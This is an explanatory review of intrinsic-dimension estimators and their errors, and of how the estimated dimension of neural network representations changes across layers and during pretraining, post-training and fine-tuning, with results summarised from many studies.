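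The minimum-spanning-tree method has a different problem in high dimensions. In its simplest form, it fits the slope m of the logarithm of the tree's length against the logarithm of the number of points, and estimates the dimension d as 1/(1 − m). In 70 dimensions the correct slope is 0.9857. A fitted slope that is 0.005 too low or too high gives an estimate of 52 or 108, respectively.

Estimates improve slowly with more data. Averaged over the 24 surfaces, TwoNN's error fell from 15.5% with 625 points to 10.8% with 5,000. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) cites a more encouraging theorem. For well-behaved manifolds of bounded curvature, the best possible estimator's worst-case probability of getting the dimension wrong falls exponentially with the sample size. But the theorem's constants are unspecified, so we can't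 use it to determine whether 2,500 points are enough.

The estimators also do not always underestimate. In a solid cube or ball, the share of the volume near the boundary approaches 100% as the dimension rises, but Binnie and colleagues point out that in a cylinder made from a (d − 1)-dimensional sphere and an interval, this share is the same for every d. They often found overestimates on SO(n), the set of rotations of n-dimensional space, which has no boundary.

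### Curved and anisotropic surfaces

DANCo and ESS were accurate on cubes but not on the strongly curved surface in the table. Its dimension is 12, but DANCo returned 17.3 and ESS 19.6, while TwoNN was off by only 1.3. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux count 720 principal curvatures at each point of such a surface, one for every pairing of the 12 directions along it with the 60 directions perpendicular to it. Bending spreads a point's neighbours into extra directions, which probably explains why DANCo and ESS, which use angles, overestimated the dimension. TwoNN's small error may be partly luck, since its usual underestimation would offset some of the effect of curvature.

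No estimator that Binnie and colleagues tested was satisfactory on nonlinear surfaces with more than six dimensions. ESS met all their other criteria, including accuracy in high dimensions and low sensitivity to its settings.

A surface can also be anisotropic, meaning it bends more in some directions than in others. Most ways of making a test surface anisotropic also make its density uneven, so Das, Iosue and Albert (2026), in *HomID*, used homogeneous spaces, whose geometry is the same at every point. One example is the Grassmannian, in which each point represents a k-dimensional plane through the origin of n-dimensional space. They compared each surface with spheres of the same intrinsic dimension and number of coordinates. Most of the six estimators did worse on the anisotropic surfaces, except on one embedding of the Grassmannian.

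Stretching the coordinates of a sphere by different random factors also worsened the estimates, although this does not change the dimension. Das and colleagues found that the errors did not correlate with simpler properties, such as local density and overall variance, but they do not claim to have proved that anisotropy causes the errors.

### Noise, density and the number of neighbours

Noise usually raises the estimates. Huang and colleagues added noise that typically shifted two points relative to each other by 40% of the distance to the tenth neighbour. DANCo's average error over the 24 surfaces rose from 6.8% to 27.7%. A version that replaced DANCo's distance ratio with the GRIDE ratio for the fifth and tenth neighbours was less accurate on clean data, with an error of 9.4%, but its error rose to only 17.6% with the noise. Noise causes larger errors when the data have many more coordinates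 than their true dimension. Binnie and colleagues found that, in 11 coordinates, a little noise left local PCA accurate on a 10-dimensional sphere but made it overestimate considerably on a 6-dimensional one.

Uneven density can push the estimates down. On the 10-dimensional surface with uneven density, which is also curved, Levina–Bickel, TwoNN, DANCo and ESS all gave estimates between 5.8 and 6.4, so four methods can agree closely and still all be about 40% too low.

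DANCo is particularly affected by another kind of unevenness, variation in scale between points. Huang and colleagues multiplied each point in the 70-dimensional Gaussian cloud by its own random factor, similar to how photographs differ in contrast. When the logarithm of the factor had a standard deviation of 0.25, DANCo's estimate fell from 71.9 to 22.8.

DANCo's estimate is too low because of the angles between neighbours. In a very high-dimensional cloud whose points are all about equally far from the centre, any three points form a nearly equilateral triangle, with angles of about 60°. When the distances from the centre vary, points closer to the centre are more likely to be neighbours. If a point's neighbours are half as far from the centre as it is, the angle between them, measured at that point, drops to about 37°. None of DANCo's simulated balls has such small average angles, and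 the penalty for the mismatch increases with the candidate dimension, so DANCo selects a low one. Comparing only the spread of the angles, not their average, brought the estimate back to 66.7.

Increasing the number of neighbours k can make one estimator more accurate and another less accurate. Binnie and colleagues sampled 10,000 points from a torus, a two-dimensional surface in three coordinates. As k increased, local PCA wrongly estimated a dimension of 3 at more points, starting on the inner side of the ring, but Levina–Bickel did so at fewer. Local PCA fits a flat patch to the neighbours, so curvature adds directions to the fit, while Levina–Bickel uses only distances, which curvature changes less.

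The effect of k also depends on the surface. With large k, Levina–Bickel estimates settled below 6 on the 6-dimensional sphere but above 6 on the set of rotations SO(4), which also has dimension 6. A correction fitted to spheres would therefore increase the error on SO(4).

### Why the rankings change

The average errors in two of the benchmarks rank the same five methods very differently.

| Estimator | Huang and colleagues, 24 surfaces | HomID, 5 families of surfaces |
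|---|---|---|
| DANCo | 6.3% | 121.5% |
| TwoNN | 11.1% | 11.5% |
| Levina–Bickel | 18.8% | 19.1% |
| Correlation dimension | 38.2% | 75.4% |
| Local PCA | 49.8% | 12.1% |

DANCo ranks last in HomID because of one family, the flag manifolds, where its estimates averaged about 6.5 times the true dimension. Its average error on the other four families was about 15%. The ranking can therefore depend on which surfaces a benchmark includes.

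The ranking of estimators can also depend on how a benchmark scores errors. Huang and colleagues report an average error of 20.2% for ESS, almost twice TwoNN's, but ESS missed by more than 10% slightly less often, on 42% of samples compared with 44% for TwoNN. Relative error penalizes ESS as heavily for returning 2.0 on a one-dimensional spiral, a miss of one dimension, as for a miss of 70 on the large cube.

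Most of the change for local PCA is probably due to its settings. On the nine-dimensional paraboloid it returned 1.0 in Huang and colleagues' tests, but 8.8 with one of the rules that Binnie and colleagues tried. Binnie and colleagues also report each estimator's best result over a range of settings, and by this measure local PCA looks accurate on almost every surface. But finding the best setting requires knowing the true dimension, and they warn that settings tuned to benchmark surfaces often fail to generalize.

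According to Das and colleagues, Tempczyk and colleagues (2026) also argue that a local estimator may score well on a benchmark because its built-in assumptions suit one type of data or one network architecture. Tempczyk and colleagues propose testing each estimator on several types of data and under controlled transformations.

### What an estimate of 20 means

Datasets with very different true dimensions can produce estimates of about 20. ESS returned 19.6 for the 12-dimensional curved surface, and TwoNN returned 18.8 for the 24-dimensional cube. DANCo returned 20.0 both for a plain 20-dimensional Gaussian cloud and for the 70-dimensional cloud with random factors that varied slightly more than in the example above. The choice of method can matter just as much for real data. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of birds, Huang and colleagues obtained 18.8 with DANCo, 25.6 with TwoNN and 34.0 with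 the version of DANCo that ignores the average angle.

If TwoNN returns 20, a user may infer that the number of points within a distance r of a typical point grows roughly as r²⁰ when r is close to the distance of its nearest neighbours. If the data also resembled 2,500 points sampled evenly and without noise from a cube, the true dimension would be about 26. But noise or curvature could have raised the estimate from a much lower value, so 20 is not a reliable lower bound.

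A useful way to check an estimate near 20 is to simulate datasets with several known dimensions and see which ones also give estimates near 20. The simulated data need the same number of points and coordinates as the real data, and similar noise and density. The check is only as reliable as that match is close. Repeating the estimate with other methods, values of k and sample sizes can reveal that it is unstable, but a stable estimate can still be wrong.

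An estimate of 20 does not mean that 20 numbers are enough to describe the data. If two datasets differ in noise, density or curvature, one with an estimate of 20 is not necessarily simpler than one with an estimate of 25. Schulte and Rügamer argue that even comparisons between layers of the same network are unreliable.

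## How does the dimension of representations vary across layers?

Researchers often use these estimators, despite their errors, to compare the layers of a network. They repeatedly find that the estimated dimension rises over the early layers, peaks, and then falls towards the output. How high it rises and whether it keeps falling depend on the network, its training task and which vectors the researchers measure.

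### Image classifiers

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) applied TwoNN to 14 convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The networks were AlexNet, eight versions of VGG and five of ResNet, all trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. For each of the seven largest categories, they passed 500 images through a network and estimated the dimension of the images' representations in each layer, then averaged the seven estimates.

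In the VGG and ResNet networks, the estimated dimension rose to between 100 and 120 about 20% to 40% of the way through the layers, then fell to around 10 at the output. Ansuini and colleagues call this shape a hunchback. They treat any value above about 20 as a lower bound, and the height of the peak is very uncertain because 500 images are far too few to measure a dimension near 100.

Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, found a similar rise and fall in two smaller networks, one trained on pictures of clothing and the other on CIFAR-10. They also measured each class separately, using two estimators. One relied on nearest neighbours. The other linked each point to its 20 nearest neighbours, measured distances along the resulting graph, and found the sphere whose distances had the most similar distribution. Both gave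 values of the order of ten. Doubling the width of the clothing network's intermediate layers changed the estimates only slightly, so they do not simply reflect the number of units.

Ansuini and colleagues also reported that networks with lower-dimensional representations in the last hidden layer, just before the output, made fewer mistakes on new images. They estimated this dimension from about 2,000 training images of all categories, and the estimates ranged from about 12 for the deepest ResNet to 25 for AlexNet. Across all 14 networks, the estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the top-5 error, which is how often the correct category is missing from a network's five best guesses. AlexNet probably strengthens this correlation because it had by far the highest error, but the correlation among the five ResNets alone was 0.99.

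The link seems much weaker in language models. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, tested 28 models on multiple-choice questions. Within the LLaMA family, a lower last-layer dimension correlated with higher accuracy, but the strength of the correlation varied greatly between datasets. Among all the models that beat the baseline accuracy, there was no correlation.

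### Linear and nearest-neighbour profiles

PCA gives a much higher dimension than TwoNN for the image classifiers. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, Ansuini and colleagues needed about 200 principal components to explain 90% of the variance, while TwoNN gave a dimension of about 18. They attribute the gap to curvature. To check this, they generated Gaussian points with the same covariance as the representations. The TwoNN estimate for these points was far higher and grew with the sample size, while the estimate for the real representations stayed stable. The low estimate must therefore depend on structure that the covariance matrix does not capture.

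The two measures also differ in how they respond to training. In VGG-16, the PCA profile had much the same shape whether the weights were trained or random, while the TwoNN profile was flat with random weights and had a hunchback shape only with trained ones. However, Recanatesi and colleagues found that the local dimension rose almost steadily with depth in an untrained ResNet, so untrained networks do not always have a flat profile.

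### Transformers trained on proteins and images

Layers are easy to compare in a transformer because they all have the same number of units. Each layer updates every token's vector, partly using information from other tokens. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues averaged each input's token vectors into a single point and applied TwoNN to the points.

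They studied three sizes of ESM-2, which learns by predicting hidden amino acids in protein sequences. On about 25,000 proteins, the estimated intrinsic dimension peaked in the first third of the network, at roughly 20, 25 and 32 from the smallest model to the largest. It then dropped to between 5 and 7 and stayed there for more than half of the layers. In the last layers it rose again, almost to its value at the input.

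In Image GPT (iGPT), which predicts an image one pixel at a time, the estimated dimension peaked at about 25, 28 and 32 in the three model sizes, measured on 90,000 ImageNet photographs. In the two larger models, the estimate fell to a minimum of 22 about 40% of the way through the layers and then rose to a second, shallower peak.

Valeriani and colleagues argue that these minima mark the layers with the most abstract information. For ESM-2, they measured the share of each protein's ten nearest neighbours that were distant evolutionary relatives, which have similar structures but very different sequences. This share was about 0.8 on the low plateau and 0.4 in the last hidden layer. For iGPT, the share of each image's 30 nearest neighbours in the same category peaked near the minimum, at 0.35 in the largest model. With 300 categories, chance would give about 0.003.

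They compare the models to autoencoders, which compress an input into a short description and then reconstruct the input from it. This fits the training tasks well, since the last layers have to recover particular amino acids or pixels and need more than a general description to do so. Researchers could also use the dimension estimates, which need no labels, to choose a layer. Searching for related proteins with plateau layers instead of the last hidden layer improved the results by about 6%.

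### The high-dimensional phase in language models

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about where abstract information appears. They studied five language models with 6.5 to 8 billion weights: OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. From each of three text collections, they drew five separate sets of 10,000 sequences, each 20 words long. They represented each sequence by its last token's vector and estimated dimension with GRIDE, typically using the 32nd and 64th nearest neighbours.

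In four of the models, the estimate was high from about layer 7 to layer 20 of 32, and in OPT it was high from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had another, usually lower, peak near the output. The estimates were on the order of ten, compared with 4,096 units per layer.

When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of each text collection before drawing the sequences, the estimate stayed low in every layer. They also found no peak in an untrained model. The peak therefore depends on both training and coherent text, but these controls do not identify which property of the text produces it. The researchers chose each neighbourhood scale by looking for a plateau, so the scales sometimes differed between the real and shuffled texts. This difference is unlikely to explain the result, because the peak remained when they halved or doubled the scale.

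To find out what the layers represent, they trained small classifiers, called probes, on each layer's vectors. Probes for sentence length and for the presence of particular words became less accurate around the start of the peak. Probes that detected swapped words, reversed clauses or an out-of-place noun or verb reached nearly their best accuracy within the peak, as did simple linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of online comments. Accuracy on these tasks mostly stayed high in later layers, so the peak seems to be where abstract information first becomes easy to extract.

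Cheng and colleagues also compared layers by their neighbours. For each sequence, they found its nearest neighbour in layer A and looked up that neighbour's rank by distance in layer B. With N sequences, the information imbalance is

Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × (average rank in B)

The imbalance from A to B is close to 0 if nearest neighbours in A are also nearest neighbours in B, and about 1 if neighbours in A don't predict neighbours in B. The imbalance from each layer to the first layer was high around the peak, so sequences that were close there had often been far apart in the first layer. The imbalance between different models was low where their peaks overlapped, so the models grouped the sequences in similar ways there.

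In models that predicted text better, the peak in dimension tended to begin earlier in the network. Across the 15 combinations of model and text collection, the rank correlation between prediction error and the relative depth at which the peak began was 0.65 (p = 0.01). The correlation between error and peak height was −0.46 (p = 0.09). Both correlations are weaker evidence than 15 independent points would provide, because each model appears three times.

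Brain recordings provide some indirect support. Researchers can predict the brain's fMRI responses to language from a language model's internal vectors, and middle layers usually work best. In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) found that how well a layer predicted these responses closely followed its intrinsic dimension. They propose that the model first composes the meaning of the text and then predicts the next word.

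The disagreement over whether abstract information belongs to the peak or to the minimum after it may arise partly because Cheng and colleagues tested for it with trained classifiers, while Valeriani and colleagues looked at neighbouring points. Suppose a representation has 31 independent coordinates with equal variance, and one of them encodes sentiment. A linear classifier can read that coordinate directly, but sentiment contributes only 1/31 of the average squared distance between two points, so it hardly affects which points are neighbours. If a later layer removes 25 of the other coordinates, the dimension falls to 6 and sentiment's contribution rises to 1/6. The classifier does no better than before, but neighbours now share sentiment much more often. Both groups could therefore be right. In a preliminary test of a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model, Valeriani and colleagues found that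 neighbours shared sentiment most often at the first minimum, as this explanation would predict.

### Which vectors do the estimates describe?

Studies also differ in which vectors they use. Averaging over tokens describes the input as a whole, and Valeriani and colleagues found that it lowers the estimate without changing the basic shape of the profile. The last token's vector is instead geared to predicting the next word. Pooling vectors from every position into one sample mixes the beginnings and ends of sentences. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, used vectors from all positions in six GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models. In the three larger models, with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, the TwoNN estimate peaked at about 20 to 22 between 40% and 60% of the way through the network, then fell to between 11 and 15 in the final layers. The peaks were similar in the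 smaller models, which have less than half as many units per layer.

Each layer of a language model has more than one vector that could be measured. The layer ends with a small feedforward network, and the model adds that network's output to a running total called the residual stream. Joshi and colleagues found that dimension across layers has a clear hump for the feedforward outputs but a smoother profile for the residual stream. The feedforward profile describes only the latest change to the representation, rather than the accumulated total that the residual stream's profile describes.

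| Study | One point is | Estimator | Peak | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansuini and colleagues, VGG and ResNet | One image, within a category | TwoNN | 100–120 | About 10 at the output |
| Valeriani and colleagues, ESM-2 | Average over a protein's tokens | TwoNN | 20–32 | 5–7, then a rise |
| Valeriani and colleagues, larger iGPT models | Average over an image's pixels | TwoNN | 28–32 | 22, then a second peak |
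| Cheng and colleagues, five language models | Last token of 20 words | GRIDE | Order of 10 | Lower, then a second peak |
| Mabrok, three larger language models | Any token in a text | TwoNN | 20–22 | 11–15 in the final layers |

The mix of words in the sample can matter as much as the choice of vector. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) compared passages that ended in a noun with passages that ended in a preposition. In the language model Qwen3-8B, the nouns had a higher dimension in nearly every layer. But the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each type, with 400 passages per word, the prepositions had the higher dimension.

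The reason is that vectors for the same word tend to cluster together. Suppose 10,000 passages end in 25 different nouns, with 400 passages for each, and we apply GRIDE to each passage's 64th and 128th nearest neighbours. Both neighbours will usually end in the same noun as the passage, so the estimate describes how context changes the vector for one word. With 250 nouns, only 39 other passages share each passage's noun, so both neighbours must end in other nouns. The estimate then describes the spread of nouns in general, which has a higher dimension. Osman and colleagues predicted that the change would begin when the number of passages per word equals the rank of the farther neighbour, which here happens at about 78 nouns (10,000/128). Their measurements matched this prediction at all six scales they tested.

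This can also distort a layer profile. Near the transition, the estimate started low and rose to the level of the higher group by the final layers. Osman and colleagues found that same-word clusters were almost pure in early and middle layers but less so near the output, so part of such a rise may come from a change in which passages are neighbours. Random text probably mixes the two cases. About one English word in twenty is "the", so roughly 500 of 10,000 random sequences would end in it, while many other final words would appear only once.

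### Why the estimate rises

The most concrete explanation for the early rise is that the first layers shrink large but irrelevant variation. Suppose 1,000 points fill a strip 10,000 units long and 1 unit wide. Consecutive points are about 10 units apart along the strip, so its width hardly affects the distances between them, and TwoNN estimates a dimension of about 1. If a layer shrinks the length to 1 unit, the points fill a square, with nearest neighbours about 0.016 units apart, and the estimate rises to about 2. Both the strip and the square are two-dimensional, so a rising estimate is consistent with Schulte and Rügamer's proof that standard network layers cannot increase the true dimension.

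Ansuini and colleagues tested this explanation on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A small network trained on it showed no early rise. They then changed the brightness of each image by a large random amount, the same for every pixel in that image, which stretched the data along one direction. The estimated dimension of the input fell from about 13 to 3. A network trained on the altered images still classified about 98% of them correctly, but its profile now had a hunchback shape. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) similarly explains the rise as an effect of finite samples. On the paper's own synthetic data, the estimate fell steadily from the first layer. There may be a parallel in animals. *Prune and distill* (2022) applied TwoNN to recordings from four visual areas of the rat brain and reports that these areas reformat image information much as deep networks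 do.

Recanatesi and colleagues instead emphasize that early layers create new features, which later layers can combine. They found that the ReLU step, which replaces negative activations with zero, multiplied the estimated dimension by 1.16 ± 0.19 on average. ReLU can bend a surface so that it spans more linear directions and make classes easier to separate, but it can't add degrees of freedom. The brightness experiment is stronger evidence because it produced the hunchback by changing only the data, but it doesn't show that brightness, or anything like it, explains the peak in language models.

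### Why the estimate falls

In a classifier, the later layers can discard whatever does not help to choose a category. Recanatesi and colleagues suggest that the noise in SGD encourages this. Let h be a hidden representation, W the output weights and y the target. If we add independent noise with variance σ² to every weight in W, the expected squared error becomes

|y − Wh|² + cσ²|h|²

where c is the number of outputs. Any part of h orthogonal to the rows of W has no effect on the first term but increases the second, so minimizing the total removes it. With ten classes, at most ten directions remain. The argument is exact only for a simplified network, and real SGD noise is not independent between weights. But when Recanatesi and colleagues added noise to the weights of a seven-layer network during training, the dimension did fall more steeply across its layers.

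The fall in dimension also depends on there being a general pattern linking images to labels. Ansuini and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorize. The network fitted the training images perfectly, but the estimated dimension of its representations grew considerably in the second half of the network.

Joshi and colleagues looked for the layer at which language models arrive at an answer. They applied each model's final output step to the residual stream after every layer and checked whether it already gave the correct option. On a broad set of exam questions, the sharpest rise in accuracy always came after the peak in dimension. They stress that this is only a correlation, and neither they nor Cheng and colleagues tested whether changing a layer's dimension would change the model's answers.

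## How does the dimension of representations change during training?

The layer profiles in the last section mostly describe networks at the end of training. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) tracks how this profile forms in ResNet152, a 152-layer image classifier, using nearest-neighbour estimates of intrinsic dimension on 90,000 images. Before training, the estimate was 45 after the first convolution and dropped to 18 in later layers. Over the first 8 to 13 epochs (passes through the training data), it rose to a peak in every layer. It then fell steadily in later layers but stayed stable in the first 10 to 30 layers.

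Dong and colleagues saw a similar late decrease in networks that predict continuous quantities. The ID of the last hidden layer generally fell during training and then levelled off. The ID of the predictions stayed close to that of the targets, as we would expect, because accurate predictions must vary as the targets do.

### Noisy labels

Compression near the output depends on the labels. The network described earlier that memorized randomly shuffled labels instead expanded its representations in the later layers. Ma and colleagues (2018) found in *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels* that when only some of the labels are wrong, a network can first compress its representations and then expand them.

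Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is a form of the pointwise dimension that researchers often estimate with the Levina–Bickel formula. *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) summarizes an earlier finding that LID falls as training proceeds with clean labels. With noisy labels, LID tends to fall and then rise in a network with little protection against overfitting, while the network's accuracy on test images rises and then falls. A plausible explanation is that the network learns the general pattern first and memorizes the exceptions later. To label one picture of a cat as a dog, it has to separate that picture from very similar pictures of cats, which adds new variation to the representation.

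Because the experimenters control the labels, comparing training on clean and noisy labels shows that label noise causes the later rise in dimension. The link between dimension and test accuracy is only a correlation, since memorization could both raise dimension and lower accuracy.

### Three phases of language-model pretraining

Li and colleagues studied published checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) from two families of language models, OLMo-2, with 1 and 7 billion weights, and Pythia, with 160 million to 12 billion. They ran each checkpoint on 15,000 sequences of web text, up to 512 tokens long, and computed the covariance matrix of the last-layer vectors of the sequences' final tokens.

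Their first measure was RankMe, which here means the effective rank of the covariance eigenvalues. The second, α-ReQ, describes how quickly the eigenvalues shrink. If the i-th largest eigenvalue is roughly proportional to i⁻ᵅ, α-ReQ is the exponent α. With 100 directions, an exponent of 0 gives a RankMe of 100, an exponent of 1 gives about 40, and an exponent of 2 gives about 5. RankMe also depends on the number of directions. With 1,000 directions, an exponent of 1 gives a RankMe of about 180.

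The training loss fell almost steadily, but RankMe fell, rose and fell again.

| Phase | RankMe | Model behaviour in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| Warmup | Falls rapidly | Repetitive text that ignores the context |
| Entropy-seeking | Grows two- to threefold | Predictions increasingly match short sequences in the training data |
| Compression-seeking | Falls | Accuracy on factual questions rises sharply |

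The warmup phase occurred while the learning rate was rising from a low starting value. The three phases also appeared in intermediate layers and did not depend on the number or length of the text sequences. More phases may follow, because the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training.

Li and colleagues measured how closely the Pythia models followed short sequences by comparing them with an ∞-gram model. This model finds the longest ending of the current text that occurs in the training data, and predicts the next token from what followed it there. On questions from the TriviaQA dataset, that ending was at most four tokens long in 72% of cases. The rank correlation between the Pythia and ∞-gram probabilities peaked late in the entropy-seeking phase, then levelled off or fell slightly.

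Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both the entropy-seeking and compression-seeking phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, improved mostly during the compression-seeking phase.

Across the checkpoints of six models, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with RankMe, with coefficients between −0.62 and −0.89. Accuracy also improved while RankMe was rising, so a lower RankMe does not always accompany better answers. Quantities that change over training often correlate even if neither affects the other, and Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

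One experiment intervened on the representations of the 1-billion-weight Pythia model. Keeping only the ten directions with the most variance cut the model's SciQ accuracy from 84% to 23%, about what guessing among four options would give. Removing only those ten directions left accuracy at 85%. The model therefore relies on many directions that contribute little variance, and a fall in RankMe does not mean that it has stopped using them. The experiment does not test whether the compression-seeking phase itself improves the model.

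### Why might pretraining expand and then compress?

Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a small linear model. It turns an input x into features f = θx, then into a score Wf for each class, which plays the role of a word. Training minimizes cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. If the features and W start out suitably balanced, they share the same singular values σᵢ, which change at the rate

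dσᵢ/dt = η gᵢ σᵢ

where η is the learning rate and gᵢ depends on how well the current prediction errors line up with direction i. The errors at the start come mostly from the commonest classes, so the model separates these first. The features then spread out as its predictions for these classes become more confident, which raises the effective rank. Rare classes separate last. With fewer feature dimensions than classes, the model has to reuse existing directions for them, and it puts most of the new information into the largest one.

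Growth in proportion to σᵢ cannot explain the final compression on its own. If every gᵢ were equal, all the singular values would grow by the same factor, and the effective rank would not change. The effective rank falls only if the directions with the largest singular values also have the largest gᵢ, which depends on the data and the remaining errors.

The compression-seeking phase disappeared when Li and colleagues made all classes equally common, gave the model nearly as many feature dimensions as classes, or replaced cross-entropy with squared error. These interventions provide causal evidence, but only for a linear model whose inputs do not interfere with one another. Li and colleagues left the extension to transformers for future work.

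Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, also found expansion followed by compression in OLMo-2, using mutual information instead of dimension. They sorted the representations by their angles to a set of random directions and estimated how much information this sorting gave about the input tokens. In the models with 7 and 32 billion weights, this information rose and then fell. In the 1-billion-weight model, it also rose, but then oscillated without falling much.

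This seems to conflict with the compression-seeking phase that Li and colleagues found in models of this size and smaller, but a model can concentrate its variance without discarding information. For example, stretching a cloud of points along one axis can lower its effective rank, but shrinking that axis by the same factor recovers the original cloud exactly.

### Meaning and surface complexity

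Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, compared TwoNN with a PCA dimension, the number of components needed to explain 99% of the variance. They used an artificial grammar that produces 17-word sentences about people and animals. Each sentence has 12 degrees of freedom, each a choice among 50 options. Tying neighbouring choices together in groups of two, three or four reduces this to 6, 4 or 3 degrees of freedom without changing how often each word appears. They also made a second version of each of the four datasets by shuffling the words within every sentence.

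In Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion weights, the TwoNN estimate dropped sharply just before step 1,000, and the layers then settled at different values. Accuracy on a range of language and reasoning tasks began to rise at about the same step. The PCA dimension also changed abruptly around then, so this shift is probably the same event as the end of the warmup phase in Li and colleagues' results. The shift also occurred on shuffled sentences, so it does not depend on the text making sense.

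By the end of training, shuffling lowered the TwoNN estimate but raised the PCA dimension. Lee and colleagues compared both with the size of each dataset after compression by gzip. This size is a measure of surface complexity, because gzip shortens text by exploiting repeated strings. Across the eight datasets, the PCA dimension had a rank correlation with compressed size of at least 0.86 in seven of nine models. For TwoNN, the correlation was between −0.36 and 0.05. They conclude that linear dimension reflects the form of the text, while intrinsic dimension reflects its meaning.

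The checkpoints support the part about meaning. Early in training, sentences with 12 degrees of freedom had a higher TwoNN estimate than sentences with 3, whether or not they were shuffled. From about step 1,000, this difference nearly vanished for shuffled text but settled at about 25 for coherent text.

But the near-zero correlations exaggerate the contrast. Among coherent sentences, the TwoNN estimate and the file size both rise with the degrees of freedom. The overall correlation is weak because shuffling raises the file size but lowers the estimate. Shuffled text also differs from the models' training text, which could lower the estimate for reasons unrelated to meaning.

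Shuffling also changes the final word. Every coherent sentence in the grammar ends with an occupation, while a shuffled one can end with any of its words, including "the". Lee and colleagues measured the last token's vector, and Osman and colleagues found that its dimension depends on the type of word. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because shuffling also changes the final word of five-word sentences and made almost no difference to them.

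Lee and colleagues also computed the participation ratio but did not interpret it, because it was sometimes lower than the TwoNN estimate, which they believed was mathematically impossible. The ratio can be lower when the variance is unequal across directions, as the flat ten-dimensional cloud in the first section shows.

### Post-training

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further to make it more useful. Li and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-weight model based on Llama 3.1, through three stages of this further training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. RankMe rose steadily during the first two stages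 and fell steadily during the third.

They relate the fall to a loss of variety in the model's answers. After RLVR, the model was more likely to solve problems from a mathematics competition within 16 attempts, but less likely within 256. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 15% chance of success within 16 attempts and a 92% chance within 256. Success within 256 attempts can therefore depend on rare solutions, some of which RLVR seems to have removed.

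The evidence covers one model, and each stage used different data and started from the previous stage's weights. It therefore cannot separate the effect of the training method from the effects of the data or the order of the stages. Conklin and colleagues found that post-training hardly changed their information measure, so the shifts in RankMe may mostly reflect a redistribution of variance.

Measuring only the last layer can also miss opposite changes in other layers. *Beyond Temperature* (2026) examines hyperfitting, which means fine-tuning a language model on a small dataset until its training loss is nearly zero. The effective dimensionality of layers 11 to 21 fell, while that of layer 22 rose by about 81.

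### Local dimension during fine-tuning

In *Less is More*, Ruppik and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning lowered a nearest-neighbour estimate of the dimension of a model's last-layer token vectors. They sampled up to 60,000 of these vectors, applied TwoNN to each token's neighbourhood (usually 128 points), and averaged the results.

Fine-tuning RoBERTa, a model that predicts hidden words, on a collection of dialogues lowered the local dimension on new dialogues from the same collection by 1.19 standard deviations. On Wikipedia and Reddit text, the local dimension changed by 0.1 standard deviations or less. This result does not contradict the rise in RankMe during supervised fine-tuning, because the two studies used different models, data and definitions of dimension.

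In three further experiments, Ruppik and colleagues compared local dimension with performance during training:

- **Convergence.** A model learned to keep track of what a user wants during a conversation. Its validation loss (the loss on examples held out from training) reached its minimum after 7,500 batches, but its accuracy kept improving and its local dimension kept falling. Both levelled off at around 25,000 batches.
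- **Overfitting.** A model learned to recognize emotions in dialogue. Its local dimension fell from 9.94 to 7.25 in the first epoch, then rose to about 8. Validation loss increased strongly after the first epoch, although a score that gives every emotion equal weight continued to improve for about two more.
- **Grokking.** A small transformer learned addition modulo 197 from a fraction of all possible sums. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and learns to solve new ones only much later. The local dimension of the training data rose in every run, then dropped in the runs that grokked. It stayed mostly flat when the training set contained only 10% or 15% of the sums, and these runs did not generalize within 60,000 steps.

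Ruppik and colleagues suggest that developers could use local dimension to monitor training without labelled validation data. The grokking result is appealing because training accuracy was nearly perfect in all runs and couldn't be used to tell which would generalize. The drop in dimension coincided with the rise in validation accuracy, so it may offer little advance warning of grokking, although the researchers say that the dimension predicts it. The absolute values depend on the sample and neighbourhood sizes, and Ruppik and colleagues advise comparing each run only with its own starting value.

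### The starting point

Some of the disagreement about the direction of change may come from where training starts. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to forecast time series such as sales or temperatures. One started from its pretrained language-model weights and the other from random weights. They calculated the effective rank of each of the 28 layers on 10,000 stretches of data and averaged the results.

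In the version that started from random weights, the average effective rank fell from about 440 to about 10 within 500 steps, and it fell in nearly all layers together. In the pretrained version, the average started at about 50 and fell gradually to about 27, as the rank fell in the early and late layers but rose in layers 8 to 17.

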